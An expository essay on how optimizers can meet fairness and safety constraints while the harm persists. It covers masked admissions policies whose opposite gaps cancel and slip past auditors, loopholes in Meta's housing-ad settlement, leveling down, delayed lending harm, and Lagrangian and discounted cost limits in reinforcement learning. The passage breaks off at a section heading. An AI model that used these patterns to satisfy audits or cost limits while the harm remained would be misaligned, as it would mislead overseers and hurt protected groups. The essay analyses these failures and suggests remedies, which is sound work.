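The university admits 30 students and 25 of them graduate, a graduation rate of 5/6. Ten admissions are enough to create the offsetting gap because group 0 has only 20 applicants in department A. The constraint compares rates, so the university can offset a gap with few admissions by favoring a small group.

In this example, the averaged constraint does not reduce the number of graduates. The masked policy produces 25, the most any policy can with 30 places, because only 20 applicants are certain to graduate and the others have at most an even chance. Without any constraint, the university could also reach 25 by admitting the same 20 people in B and giving the other ten places to 5% of each group in A. The average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, would then be 1/3, compared with 2/3 under the masked policy. A university that switches to the masked policy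 to satisfy the regulator therefore doubles the unfairness within departments.

The averaged requirement also puts no useful bound on this kind of harm. If two departments are equally large, gaps of +1 and −1, the largest possible, average to zero and satisfy the requirement exactly.

### Why the optimum seldom complies

With k departments, a policy consists of 2k probabilities. The strict requirement and the fixed number of places impose k + 1 equations, so the policy can vary in k − 1 directions. Under the averaged requirement, it can vary in 2k − 2. For ten departments, that is 9 directions compared with 18. The optimum under the averaged requirement also meets the strict one only if none of the additional directions offers a higher reward. The optimizer can violate the strict requirement without intending to deceive anybody, because the linear program contains no information about the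 regulator's aim.

Suppose the regulator accepts gaps of up to five percentage points, and someone picks all 20 probabilities for ten equally large departments uniformly at random. About 30% of these policies have an average gap within the limit, but only about one in 13 billion stays within it in every department. In general, Yang and colleagues find that the share of acceptable policies shrinks in proportion to the tolerance when the requirement applies to the average, and in proportion to the tolerance's kth power when it applies to each of k departments.

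They also state the stronger result that if the groups apply to departments in different proportions, or a group's graduation rate varies between departments, masking beats every compliant policy except in a set of cases with measure zero. A randomly drawn case would therefore have no chance of being an exception.

A small example shows that this is too strong. Suppose departments A and B each have 100 applicants from each group, with 40 places in total. In A, 91% of group 1 and 89% of group 0 would graduate, and in B, 10% of everyone would. The best compliant policy admits 20 people from each group in A, for 36 expected graduates. Moving one of these places from group 0 to group 1 gains 0.02 graduates and opens a gap of two points. To offset the gap, the university has to replace two people admitted in A with two people from group 0 in B, which loses about 1.6 graduates. Masking therefore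 lowers the expected number of graduates here, and it still would if all the figures were slightly different, so the exceptions are not a negligible set.

The general tendency still holds after this correction. A compliant solution is optimal only if no swap between departments would improve it, and each additional department adds more possible swaps. A compliant optimum therefore becomes unlikely when there are many departments that differ in who applies and how well those applicants do.

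### What makes masking more profitable

For a small number of places, Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gain. The best compliant policy then admits only from the best department, i, whose graduation rate is w. A masked policy favors one group in i and the other group in a second department, j. Write q for the favored group's share of the applicants in each department and γ for its graduation rate there. The students admitted through this swap graduate at the rate

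R = (q_i γ_i + q_j γ_j) / (q_i + q_j)

and the university gains at least ρ(R − w) graduates per applicant whenever R exceeds w. The shares q act as weights because opening a gap of a given size takes more admissions when the favored group is larger. In the two-department case, R is (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) / 0.3 = 5/6 and w is 1/2. With ρ = 0.1, the gain is 1/30 of all applicants, or 10 more graduates among 300.

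The formula contains two conditions that can make masking beneficial. First, a group's outcomes differ between strata, as when group 1 graduates at 50% in A and 100% in B. Second, the groups are unevenly distributed. If the 200 applicants in department A were split equally, the university would have to admit 50 people from group 0 in A to offset 20 admissions in B, and the best masked policy would reach a graduation rate of only about 64%. Yang and colleagues prove that masking gains nothing if neither condition holds.

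The gain also depends on how finely the optimizer can divide people up. In their experiments, coarser strata reduced the advantage of masking because the optimizer could no longer exploit differences within a stratum. They also loosened each requirement by the same amount in 100,000 randomly generated problems. The optimizer gained much more from loosening the averaged one, and the difference was larger with ten strata than with two. An optimizer that has more detailed information about people can therefore gain more from an averaged constraint, even when the constraint and the population stay the same.

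### A simulated parole board

Yang and colleagues tested how long a masked policy would go undetected, using data on American defendants compiled to study COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They simulated a parole board that has to release at least 10% of prisoners and wants as few as possible of those released to reoffend within two years. The protected attribute was minority status. They formed the strata from age, prior record, severity of charge and sex, and varied how fine the strata were.

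Yang and colleagues compared three policies: one that ignored minority status within each stratum, one that used it freely, and a masked one. As decisions accumulated, a simulated auditor tested the average effect and also tested each stratum separately, with a correction for the number of tests. They recorded how many decisions each test needed to reject each policy.

The averaged test rejected the openly discriminatory policy almost immediately. It took about as many decisions to reject the masked policy as to reject the compliant one, which it could reject only by chance. When the auditor also used the tests within strata, the masked policy still lasted more than twice as long as the openly discriminatory one, and this advantage grew with the number of strata. Yang and colleagues also added up each policy's absolute gaps across all strata until the auditor detected it. The masked policy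 had the highest total because it remained in use for so long.

The auditor eventually caught the masked policy, so the experiment shows only that masking can delay detection. The policies also came from a linear program that used estimated reoffending rates, and a real parole board optimizes much less precisely. The experiment is therefore better evidence about automated systems that rank cases by a predicted outcome than about parole boards.

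Masking works better than simple randomization. In 100 random problems with three strata, Yang and colleagues had a policy discriminate openly in a third of its decisions and comply in the rest. For the same time until detection, masking earned more reward than such mixtures. Mixing shrinks every gap but doesn't change its sign, so the gaps still add up in the average.

### Groups that pass separately and fail in combination

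Opposite errors can also cancel when a constraint checks each protected attribute separately. In a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, a classifier that accepts all the black men, all the white women and no one else has a 50% acceptance rate for each sex and each race. The rate for men is the average of 100% for black men and 0% for white men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* to introduce what they call fairness gerrymandering.

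An average can hide opposite errors in subgroups even when nobody intends it to. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained linear classifiers on four real datasets on crime rates in American communities, law students' bar exams, school performance and adult incomes. They equalized false positive rates, the share of actual negatives that a classifier labels positive, across groups defined by one attribute at a time. They then searched for combinations of attributes with unequal rates and often found large violations. The datasets were small, with between 396 and 2,053 records, and the researchers measured fairness on the same records they had used for training. The study shows that ordinary training can produce the problem, but not how common it is in deployed systems.

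Their remedy is to impose the constraint on a large family of subgroups at once. A classifier satisfies subgroup fairness for acceptance rates if, for every subgroup g in the family,

(share of the population in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

Here γ is the tolerance. The family might consist of all combinations of the protected attributes. It cannot include every set of people, since a critic could then pick out exactly those whom the classifier got wrong and call them a subgroup. Because the condition multiplies the deviation by the size of the subgroup, it constrains small subgroups only weakly. With γ = 0.01, the rate in a subgroup that makes up 20% of the population can deviate by at most five percentage points, but the rate in a subgroup that makes up 1% can take any value.

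Kearns and colleagues train such a classifier through a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the auditor looks for the subgroup with the worst violation, and the learner retrains with penalties for violations in the subgroups found so far. If both players solve their problems perfectly, one version of the game provably produces a nearly optimal classifier that approximately satisfies all the constraints. In the experiments, a simpler version with imperfect searches usually converged too, and made the classifiers much fairer with a mild loss of accuracy.

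Finding unfairly treated subgroups is the difficult part. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is about as hard as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes, because a subgroup with an unusual acceptance rate helps predict decisions, and a rule that predicts them well identifies such a subgroup. This prediction problem is intractable in the worst case even for simple combinations of attributes, although standard learning methods often solve it on real data. In practice, the guarantee is therefore limited by how well the auditor can search for these subgroups.

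A related method, multicalibration, applies to predicted probabilities. If a hospital gives patients a risk score of 0.3, about 30% of them should have the predicted event, and multicalibration requires this in every subgroup of a chosen family, including overlapping ones. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ samples when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, compared with on the order of 1/ε² for plain calibration. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data for multicalibration, compared with 100 times as much for plain calibration. The number of groups adds only a logarithmic factor to the known upper bound. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), checking whether someone else's predictor is multicalibrated can take more computation than training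 a multicalibrated predictor from scratch.

Both methods stop opposite errors from canceling out between subgroups only if those subgroups are in the chosen family. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes this point about standard multicalibration, whose guarantees cover only subgroups specified in advance or found by the auditor. The number of intersections grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes, and an optimizer may also use features that nobody listed.

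### Checking every stratum

In the two-department case, an auditor who compares the groups within each department will see that department A admits nobody from group 1. It is less clear whether this comparison still works when the permitted variable is continuous, like income, or takes a thousand values.

An auditor who checks every value of the permitted variable is testing conditional independence, meaning that the decision and the protected attribute are unrelated once the permitted variable is known. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no general test for this can work when the permitted variable is continuous. If a test wrongly flags compliant decision-makers at most 5% of the time, whatever their data look like, it also flags any given violator at most 5% of the time, which is no better than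 flagging people at random, however large the sample.

The proof relies on information hidden in digits that nobody looks at. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a variable whose thirtieth decimal place influences two others. Suppose a lender may use income but not sex, and it discriminates between men and women with the same income. Now suppose a second lender uses income alone, including its thirtieth decimal place, which happens to encode the applicant's sex. The second lender is compliant, but its records look practically the same as the first's, so a test that rarely flags it must also rarely flag the lender that discriminates.

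*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) extends the result to tests that keep false accusations below 5% only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Every such test catches some violations hardly more often than accusing at random would. But Sutherland constructs a test of this kind that does better than chance against every violation and reliably catches those above a chosen size.

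Auditors can avoid the impossibility if they assume that behavior changes smoothly with income, or if they know how the protected attribute is distributed at each income level. The theorem also doesn't apply if the permitted variable takes separate values, such as departments, because an auditor can then run an ordinary test within each one. Yang and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason masked policies are hard to detect, but their own model uses separate strata, where the difficulty is getting enough data.

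Shah and Peters propose a workable test for continuous variables, but it also relies on an average. The auditor predicts the decision and the protected attribute from the permitted variable, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated overall. As He and colleagues point out, this averages the dependence over all values of the permitted variable, so positive dependence at some values can cancel negative dependence at others. The masked admissions policy would fail this test, because the test weights departments differently and gives an average covariance of about 0.023 instead of 0. But an optimizer constrained by this covariance could make the departments' opposite biases cancel under the new weights.

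With separate strata, the cost of checking each one is simple to calculate. Suppose both groups are equally large, acceptance rates are near 50%, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a single stratum, the number of decisions needed from each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

or 3,140 in total. With a thousand strata, the auditor has to lower the risk of a false alarm in each test to 0.05/1,000, because otherwise about 50 compliant strata would raise one. This replaces 1.96 with 4.06 and increases the requirement to about 9,600 decisions per stratum. Since the gap could be in any of them, the auditor needs 9.6 million decisions altogether.

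An auditor can also pool the strata without letting gaps cancel, by squaring the standardized gap in each one before adding them up. The same assumptions then give these approximate totals for a thousand equally large strata:

| Gaps to detect | Averaged test | Separate tests | Pooled squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points in one stratum only | 3.1 billion | 9.6 million | 47 million |
| +5 points in half of the strata, −5 in the rest | never | 490,000 | 47,000 |

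Pooling strata detects widespread masking with far fewer samples than testing each stratum separately, but it is worse at finding a single bad stratum. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a pooled test of this kind and proves that, up to a constant factor, no test needs fewer samples. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, doubling the number of strata multiplies the required sample by about 1.4 to 1.8 if the total departure from independence stays the same. That total weights each stratum by its share of the population, so a severe gap in a tiny stratum adds little to it.

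These calculations assume that the auditor uses the same strata as the optimizer. Suppose the auditor compares groups by department, while the university's model also distinguishes applicants by school and postcode. Within each department, the model can favor a group's applicants from some schools and disfavor those from others, keeping the department's overall gap at zero. The auditor cannot detect this, however many decisions it examines, unless it also records each applicant's school.

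## Fairness targets that are met while the harm remains

A company can meet a fairness target without opposite errors canceling out and still do little for the people the regulator wants to protect. The 2022 settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta is an unusually well-documented case because its formulas are public and outside researchers have tested the system Meta built to satisfy them.

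The Justice Department's case against Meta concerned housing ads. An advertiser can choose a neutral audience, but the platform may still show the ad mostly to one group because its algorithms predict who is likely to click. According to the department's summary, the government alleged that these algorithms relied partly on characteristics the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the act then allowed, and stopped using one targeting tool for housing ads. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which makes the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it.

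### What the settlement measures

An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. An ad's eligible audience consists of all users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For a group g, such as women, the settlement compares two ratios:

eligible ratio = past impressions of eligible users in g / past impressions of all eligible users

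delivery ratio = this ad's impressions shown to g / all of this ad's impressions

The ad's "variance" is half the sum, over all groups, of the absolute difference between the two ratios. This is not the variance of statistics textbooks. It is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the ratios match. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. If the eligible ratios are 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, and the delivery ratios are 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is

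½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

so moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would produce a match.

Meta computes the figure separately for sex and for race, which it estimates from surnames and zip codes. The settlement sets a minimum for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within 10% or within 5%, but doesn't limit the variance of any single ad. These are the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the results for January to April 2024 in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta proposed Guidehouse as the outside reviewer, and the Justice Department accepted it.

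| Attribute | Variance limit | Required coverage | Coverage in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta also met four slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse found several flaws in the data, such as audience samples that were too small, and recalculated coverage on the assumption that every affected ad had broken the limits. Meta still met all the targets, although it only narrowly met one, with 80.3% coverage against a required 80.1%.

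Sources differ on which ads count toward the eligible ratio. Imana and colleagues say each user is weighted by impressions of all kinds of ads, while Guidehouse, citing the settlement, says only housing ads count. The difference matters if past delivery was skewed. Suppose an audience contains 100 men who each saw three housing ads last month and 100 women who each saw one. Under Guidehouse's description, the eligible ratios are 0.75 for men and 0.25 for women, so a new ad that goes to men three times out of four has a variance of zero. If men and women see equally many ads overall, the other weighting gives the same ad a variance of 0.25. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends setting fairness goals independently of past ad delivery.

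### How Meta's system changes an audience

Whenever Meta has a slot to fill, the ads that could appear there compete in an auction. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how Meta's engineers changed this auction for housing ads. An ad's total bid becomes

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

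Suppose an advertiser bids 10 for a housing ad with a quality score of 4, and the ad's strongest rival has a total bid of 17. With a multiplier of 1 on the advertiser's bid, the housing ad loses, 14 to 17. With a multiplier of 1.5, its total rises to 19 and it wins.

One program, or controller, handles the variance for sex and another handles the variance for race. Each predicts whether showing the ad to a given user would help a group that has so far received too few impressions. The controllers use a numerical summary of the user's activity, along with group totals to which Meta adds random noise for privacy. They don't receive the user's own sex or race. The system raises the bid if both controllers' outputs support it.

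One version of the system leaves the bid unchanged in all other cases, and another lowers it. The upward multiplier puts the ad first in about 40% of auctions, while the downward one puts it last in about 85%, so the system is better at withholding an ad than at delivering it.

In a two-week experiment on Meta's platforms, Timmaraju and colleagues compared the ordinary auction with a version that only raises bids and one that also lowers them. Raising bids alone reduced the share of ads outside the 10% limit by 54% for gender and 30% for race. Raising and lowering them reduced it by 76% and 54%, which the researchers attribute to the additional flexibility. But lowering a bid only makes the ad less likely to reach someone in an overserved group. It doesn't show the ad to anyone else unless the advertiser later uses the unspent money to buy an impression elsewhere.

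Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes an addition to earlier safeguards. Meta had already stopped housing advertisers from targeting by gender, age or zip code, but people's interests and activity could still skew who saw an ad. The new system corrects this skew whatever its cause. Meta concedes that the system cannot perfectly achieve several goals at once, and that it has few chances to correct who sees an ad with few impressions. Meta also considers the choice of baseline an open question.

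### What the terms allow

Meta could satisfy the settlement's formulas in several ways without helping the people the Fair Housing Act protects. For example, the formulas count impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues describe an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the ad's variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have learned about the home.

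A platform can also lower variance by showing an ad less. Suppose an ad with equal eligible ratios for women and men has 600 impressions among women and 400 among men, for a variance of 0.1. If the platform withholds 200 of the women's impressions, the variance falls to zero, but no man sees the ad more often than before. This is leveling down, which closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The settlement does not require total impressions to stay constant.

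Coverage creates a different loophole because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much toward the target as one with a million. A platform could correct its small ads and leave its largest ones alone. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024 and had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81% target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit. If these were the largest ads, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with 19% if the platform chose them at random. For the 61% target at the 5% limit, the exempt ads could account for 90% of impressions. These figures assume that budgets for housing ads are as unequal as those for political ads, which Imana and colleagues consider consistent with other data Meta has published.

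The formulas also treat sex and race separately, so they don't cover combinations such as black women, where fairness gerrymandering can occur. Ebadolahi points out that the system doesn't address other protected characteristics, such as disability or national origin.

### What the experiments found

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran two copies of each ad and declared one as housing to switch the system on. None of the six ads was really about housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads and might have rejected the undeclared copy. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two education programs, insurance and a financial product.

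Each copy had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours to an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of black and white people, and of men and women. The two copies went to separate audiences so they would not bid against each other. Testing six ads for two attributes with three sets of audiences gave 36 pairs.

The system did what the settlement requires. For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With it, the variance fell below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. The variance for gender needed less correction, since 15 of 18 ads were already below 5%. These figures make the system look slightly better than it is. Meta doesn't publish the eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the adjusted ads, and those ratios tend to be close to their own average. However, their estimate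 of 42% for black users is close to the 43% they calculated from the number of voters Meta could match to accounts.

With the system on, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. The two results are nearly the same finding, because each copy had the same budget. If $20 reaches 9.8% fewer people, the cost per person rises by about 11%.

Imana and colleagues looked for leveling down in the hair-product ad, which they expected to reach mostly black women without the system. In four of six pairs, both groups saw the ad less when the system was on. In a fifth, one group saw it much less and the other did not gain by a similar amount. A loss for both groups is worse than leveling down requires, but six small purchases of a single ad aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

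The loss could also be larger or smaller in real housing campaigns. The experiment's ads ran for one day, while Timmaraju and colleagues found that the system's effect across Meta's ads took about two weeks to stabilize. Competition from other advertisers may also have differed between the paired audiences. The direction of the result is more credible than the exact percentages because it fits a mechanism that withholds ads more reliably than it delivers them.

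There is much less evidence that Meta used the other loopholes. Imana and colleagues found that ads reached fewer people, but they did not find that Meta balanced its figures by showing ads repeatedly to the same users. They present the exemption of large ads as a hypothetical. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, because coverage for race was 82.9% among ads with more than 1,000 impressions and 81.4% among all ads with at least 300. But these averages are little evidence about a campaign with a million impressions, which is far above both thresholds. Imana and colleagues recommend that the reviewer compare the sizes of the ads that meet the limit with those that don't.

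Imana and colleagues also tested employment and credit ads, to which Meta had voluntarily extended the system although no court-approved target applied. Black users received 43% to 44% of the hair-product ad's impressions when the researchers declared it as housing, but 55% to 60% when they declared it as employment or credit, not far below the 60% to 65% without the system. The test was small, with one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the court-approved targets affected how strongly Meta applied the system.

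### Splitting the budget instead

A fairness rule for ads does not have to reduce reach this much. Imana and colleagues divided the same $20 into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at white men, white women, black men and black women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under Meta's system, again in 36 experiments. In the great majority of cases, the split budget reached more people in each group they compared (black, white, male and female), and at a lower cost per person.

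This is closer to a rule-level constraint. It fixes how much money the platform spends on each group and lets the auction run normally within each budget. It also handles combinations of race and sex directly. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Each added attribute also multiplies the number of campaigns.

Housing advertisers could not use the method themselves on Meta's platforms because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options that directly describe protected characteristics. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf, using the same race estimates it uses to measure variance. Meta would then have to assign individual users to groups, which it deliberately designed its own system to avoid. The experiment shows that better outcomes were possible for the same money, but not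 that Meta could have achieved them under its privacy rules.

### The settlement in 2026

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that Meta would be subject to court oversight through June 27, 2026. The court's docket as of November 2025, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, has no entries after January 2023. Unless the parties extended the agreement in its final months, Meta's duty under it to meet the coverage targets and report on them ended in June 2026. Meta's rules for advertisers still treated housing as a special category in late August 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such pages, but this does not show whether Meta still adjusts the bids.

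### Equal error rates at everyone's expense

Leveling down can also occur in prediction tasks that don't involve buying anything. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) audited several methods for making classifiers fairer, using data from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. The four tasks included predicting people's income and employment.

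One method enforces equalized odds, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate (the share of actual positives it identifies) and the same false positive rate in every group. The method trains an ordinary model, then chooses a separate decision threshold for each group so that the rates match.

Equalizing error rates can hurt one group without helping the other. Suppose a model can identify 90% of actual positives in group A while wrongly flagging 10% of actual negatives. In group B, it identifies only 60% of positives at the same false positive rate. No threshold can raise B to A's level, so equalizing the groups at that false positive rate means lowering A to 60% as well. The average of the model's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives then falls from 90% to 75% in A and stays at 75% in B.

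In Tomar's audit, the method narrowed the gap in error rates between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 percentage points without making the worst-served group any better off. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both for the population as a whole and for whichever combination the model served worst.

Part of the loss comes from how Tomar measured it. Plain accuracy rewards a model for guessing the more common answer, while this method chooses its thresholds to do equally well on both answers. When Tomar repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on actual positives and on actual negatives, the loss was 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-served group. The averages also include runs in which Tomar hid some or all of the demographic labels from the method, because the study was mainly about missing data. The worst-served group lost accuracy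 on both measures, but the size of the loss depends on the measure and the setup.

### Why 94.2% is less alarming than it looks

Another figure from the audit seems to show severe hidden harm. Tomar took every case where a method narrowed a gap for race alone or sex alone by at least one point compared with ordinary training. Tomar then checked whether the corresponding gap between combinations of race and sex widened by at least one point, or accuracy in the worst-served combination fell by at least half a point. With the equalized-odds thresholds, at least one of these happened in 94.2% of cases.

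As a baseline, Tomar applied the same test to pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in an audit run. Nobody had tried to make either model fairer, but the test still found harm in 55.0% of cases.

The baseline is so high because the test relies on the worst of about a dozen groups, many of them small. If a model is 75% accurate in a group of 161 people, a typical size in the audit, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 points due to chance. A drop of half a point is much smaller than that. A new seed also changed which people Tomar sampled, so the baseline reflects how much a whole audit varies.

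Even so, 94.2% is far above 55.0%. Most of the difference disappears when Tomar considers only classifiers that an auditor would have accepted. For one of its main criteria, the audit excluded any method that was more than one percentage point less accurate than ordinary training. Only 256 of the 15,147 equalized-odds cases (1.7%) passed. Their rate of apparent harm was 61.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 70.1%. That interval includes the 55.0% baseline, so these cases neither clearly show additional harm nor rule it out.

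The smaller figure does little to show that the fairness constraint itself works, because a separate accuracy requirement removed the other 98.3% of cases. A developer who had to equalize error rates but not meet a minimum accuracy could have deployed any of them.

Tomar also checked whether the harm had moved to one group. On balanced accuracy, the hardest-hit group lost 5.6 points more than the population, which is less than the 6.2-point difference from changing the seed. On plain accuracy, the hardest-hit group lost 7.6 points more, which is greater than the 5.6-point difference from changing the seed. The evidence that the loss was evenly shared is therefore stronger on balanced accuracy.

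### A lending rule that hurts borrowers later

Both Meta's settlement and Tomar's audit measure a decision and its effect at about the same time. A constraint can also do harm after the auditor has recorded the decision. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. They show that a rule requiring equal acceptance rates can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

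Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a score and default subtracts 150. A borrower then gains on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits only if that chance is above 80%. A disadvantaged group has 100 applicants. Twenty of them would repay with a probability of 90%, thirty with 70% and fifty with 40%. Left alone, the lender accepts only the first twenty. As a fairness rule forces it to accept more, it continues with the next most reliable applicants:

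| Acceptance rate | Additional borrowers | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | +10.5 |
| 50% | 30 with a 70% chance of repaying | +12.75 |
| 60% | 10 with a 40% chance | +6.75 |
| 80% | 20 more with a 40% chance | −5.25 |

If the lender accepts 80% of a much larger, better-off group and keeps that rate, the rule pushes the disadvantaged group to the bottom row. The acceptance gap is zero, but the group's average score has fallen, and its members will find it harder to borrow next time. A common rate of 50% would also close the gap, and it would leave the group better off than having no rule. A regulator who measures only the gap therefore cannot tell the helpful rate from the harmful one.

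The model follows a single round of loans and measures welfare only by credit scores. A borrower who defaults may still have gained from the loan, for instance by keeping a business open for another year. But the example depends only on harm that comes after the measurement, not on bad faith or a hidden subgroup.

### Results at a single level of capability

These cases show that an optimizer can satisfy a fairness constraint without benefiting the people it should protect. They do not show that the problem gets worse as optimizers improve, because none of the studies varied capability systematically. Imana and colleagues compared Meta's system with having no such system and with a split budget, but not with a weaker or stronger version. Tomar came closest by replacing a simple linear model with a random forest, which can represent more complicated patterns. The share of equalized-odds cases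 with apparent harm barely changed, from 94.2% to 93.5%. A single substitution is weak evidence about the effect of much larger differences in capability.

A more capable lender can also help borrowers. Suppose the lender in the example could predict perfectly who will repay, and the rule still required it to accept 80 of the 100 applicants. On average, 59 of the 100 would repay, and the lender would accept all of them first because each is profitable. The other 21 borrowers would default, and the group's average score would rise by 12.75 points instead of falling by 5.25. Better prediction helps these borrowers because, among those who apply, the lender's profit and the borrower's score both depend on repayment. In the admissions example, by contrast, finer information about applicants let the university gain more from treating them unequally.

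## Cost limits in reinforcement learning and the behavior that satisfies them

A lender makes one decision about each applicant, but a delivery robot or an insulin pump makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Engineers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. To keep the agent safe, they can also track a second number, called the cost, and limit it. The cost might rise by 1 with every collision or every minute of dangerously low blood sugar.

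### The constrained problem

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states and actions, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, where runs begin, a reward and a cost for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that makes later steps count for less. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the feasible set as all policies with

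E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

Here C₀, C₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, and E is the average over all the runs a policy might produce. The optimizer searches this set of policies for the one with the highest expected reward, discounted in the same way.

Discounting alone can make the measured cost differ from the harm. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash with a cost of 1,000 adds the full 1,000 to the discounted total if it happens immediately, but less than 7 if it happens 500 steps later. An agent can therefore meet the limit by postponing a crash.

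### Putting a price on cost

A common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method. It charges the agent a price λ for each unit of cost and adjusts the price during training:

1. Start with some price, for example zero.
2. Train the policy to maximize its reward minus λ times its cost.
3. Measure the policy's expected cost. If it exceeds d, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If it is below d, lower λ in proportion to the slack, but never below zero.
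4. Return to step 2 with the new price.

In the earlier example, the delivery robot's fast route adds 1 to both reward and risk, and the robot's average risk may not exceed 0.3. Suppose the penalty per unit of risk rises in each round by a tenth of any excess over that limit, or falls by a tenth of any slack, and the robot takes the slow route when both routes are equally good.

| Round | Price λ | Route the robot learns | Risk minus limit | Next price |
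|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | +0.7 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.98 | fast | +0.7 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.05 | slow | −0.3 | 1.02 |
| 17 | 1.02 | slow | −0.3 | 0.99 |
| 18 | 0.99 | fast | +0.7 | 1.06 |

From round 16 on, the robot learns the fast route in three of every ten rounds, so its risk averages exactly 0.3. But no round produces a policy that takes the fast route on 30% of trips. An engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a robot that either always takes the risk or never does. Real training changes a policy gradually, so the swings are usually milder, but the engineer still has to check the final policy separately.

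Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, make this objection to Lagrangian training of language models. The method guarantees the limit only on average over the course of training, and developers cannot average the parameters of a large model's successive versions. Pandit and colleagues instead keep the price fixed and charge only for the excess:

maximize J_R − λ × max(J_C − d, 0)

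J_R and J_C are the expected reward and cost. If the robot takes the fast route on a share p of its trips and λ is 2, this objective equals p up to p = 0.3 and 0.6 − p after that, so the best choice is exactly 30%. No ordinary fixed penalty could achieve this. More generally, if expected reward lies between 0 and M, exceeding the limit by v loses λv and gains at most M, so the best policy exceeds the limit by at most M/λ.

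Pandit and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. In their experiments, however, they set λ to a moderate value without calculating the maximum reward, and no training run is certain to find the best policy. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use the method, but its guarantee does not cover the models they trained.

An agent also has to estimate the future cost of its actions, and it can systematically underestimate that cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies this bias as a key reason why agents break their limits during training. The bias can arise simply because the agent prefers actions with lower estimated costs. If two actions both have a true cost of 1 and the agent estimates them at 0.8 and 1.2, it will prefer the first and expect a cost of 0.8. The paper's method records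 risky regions and adds an extra cost when the agent returns to them. In the paper's experiments, this greatly reduced violations at similar levels of reward.

### What a limit on the average permits

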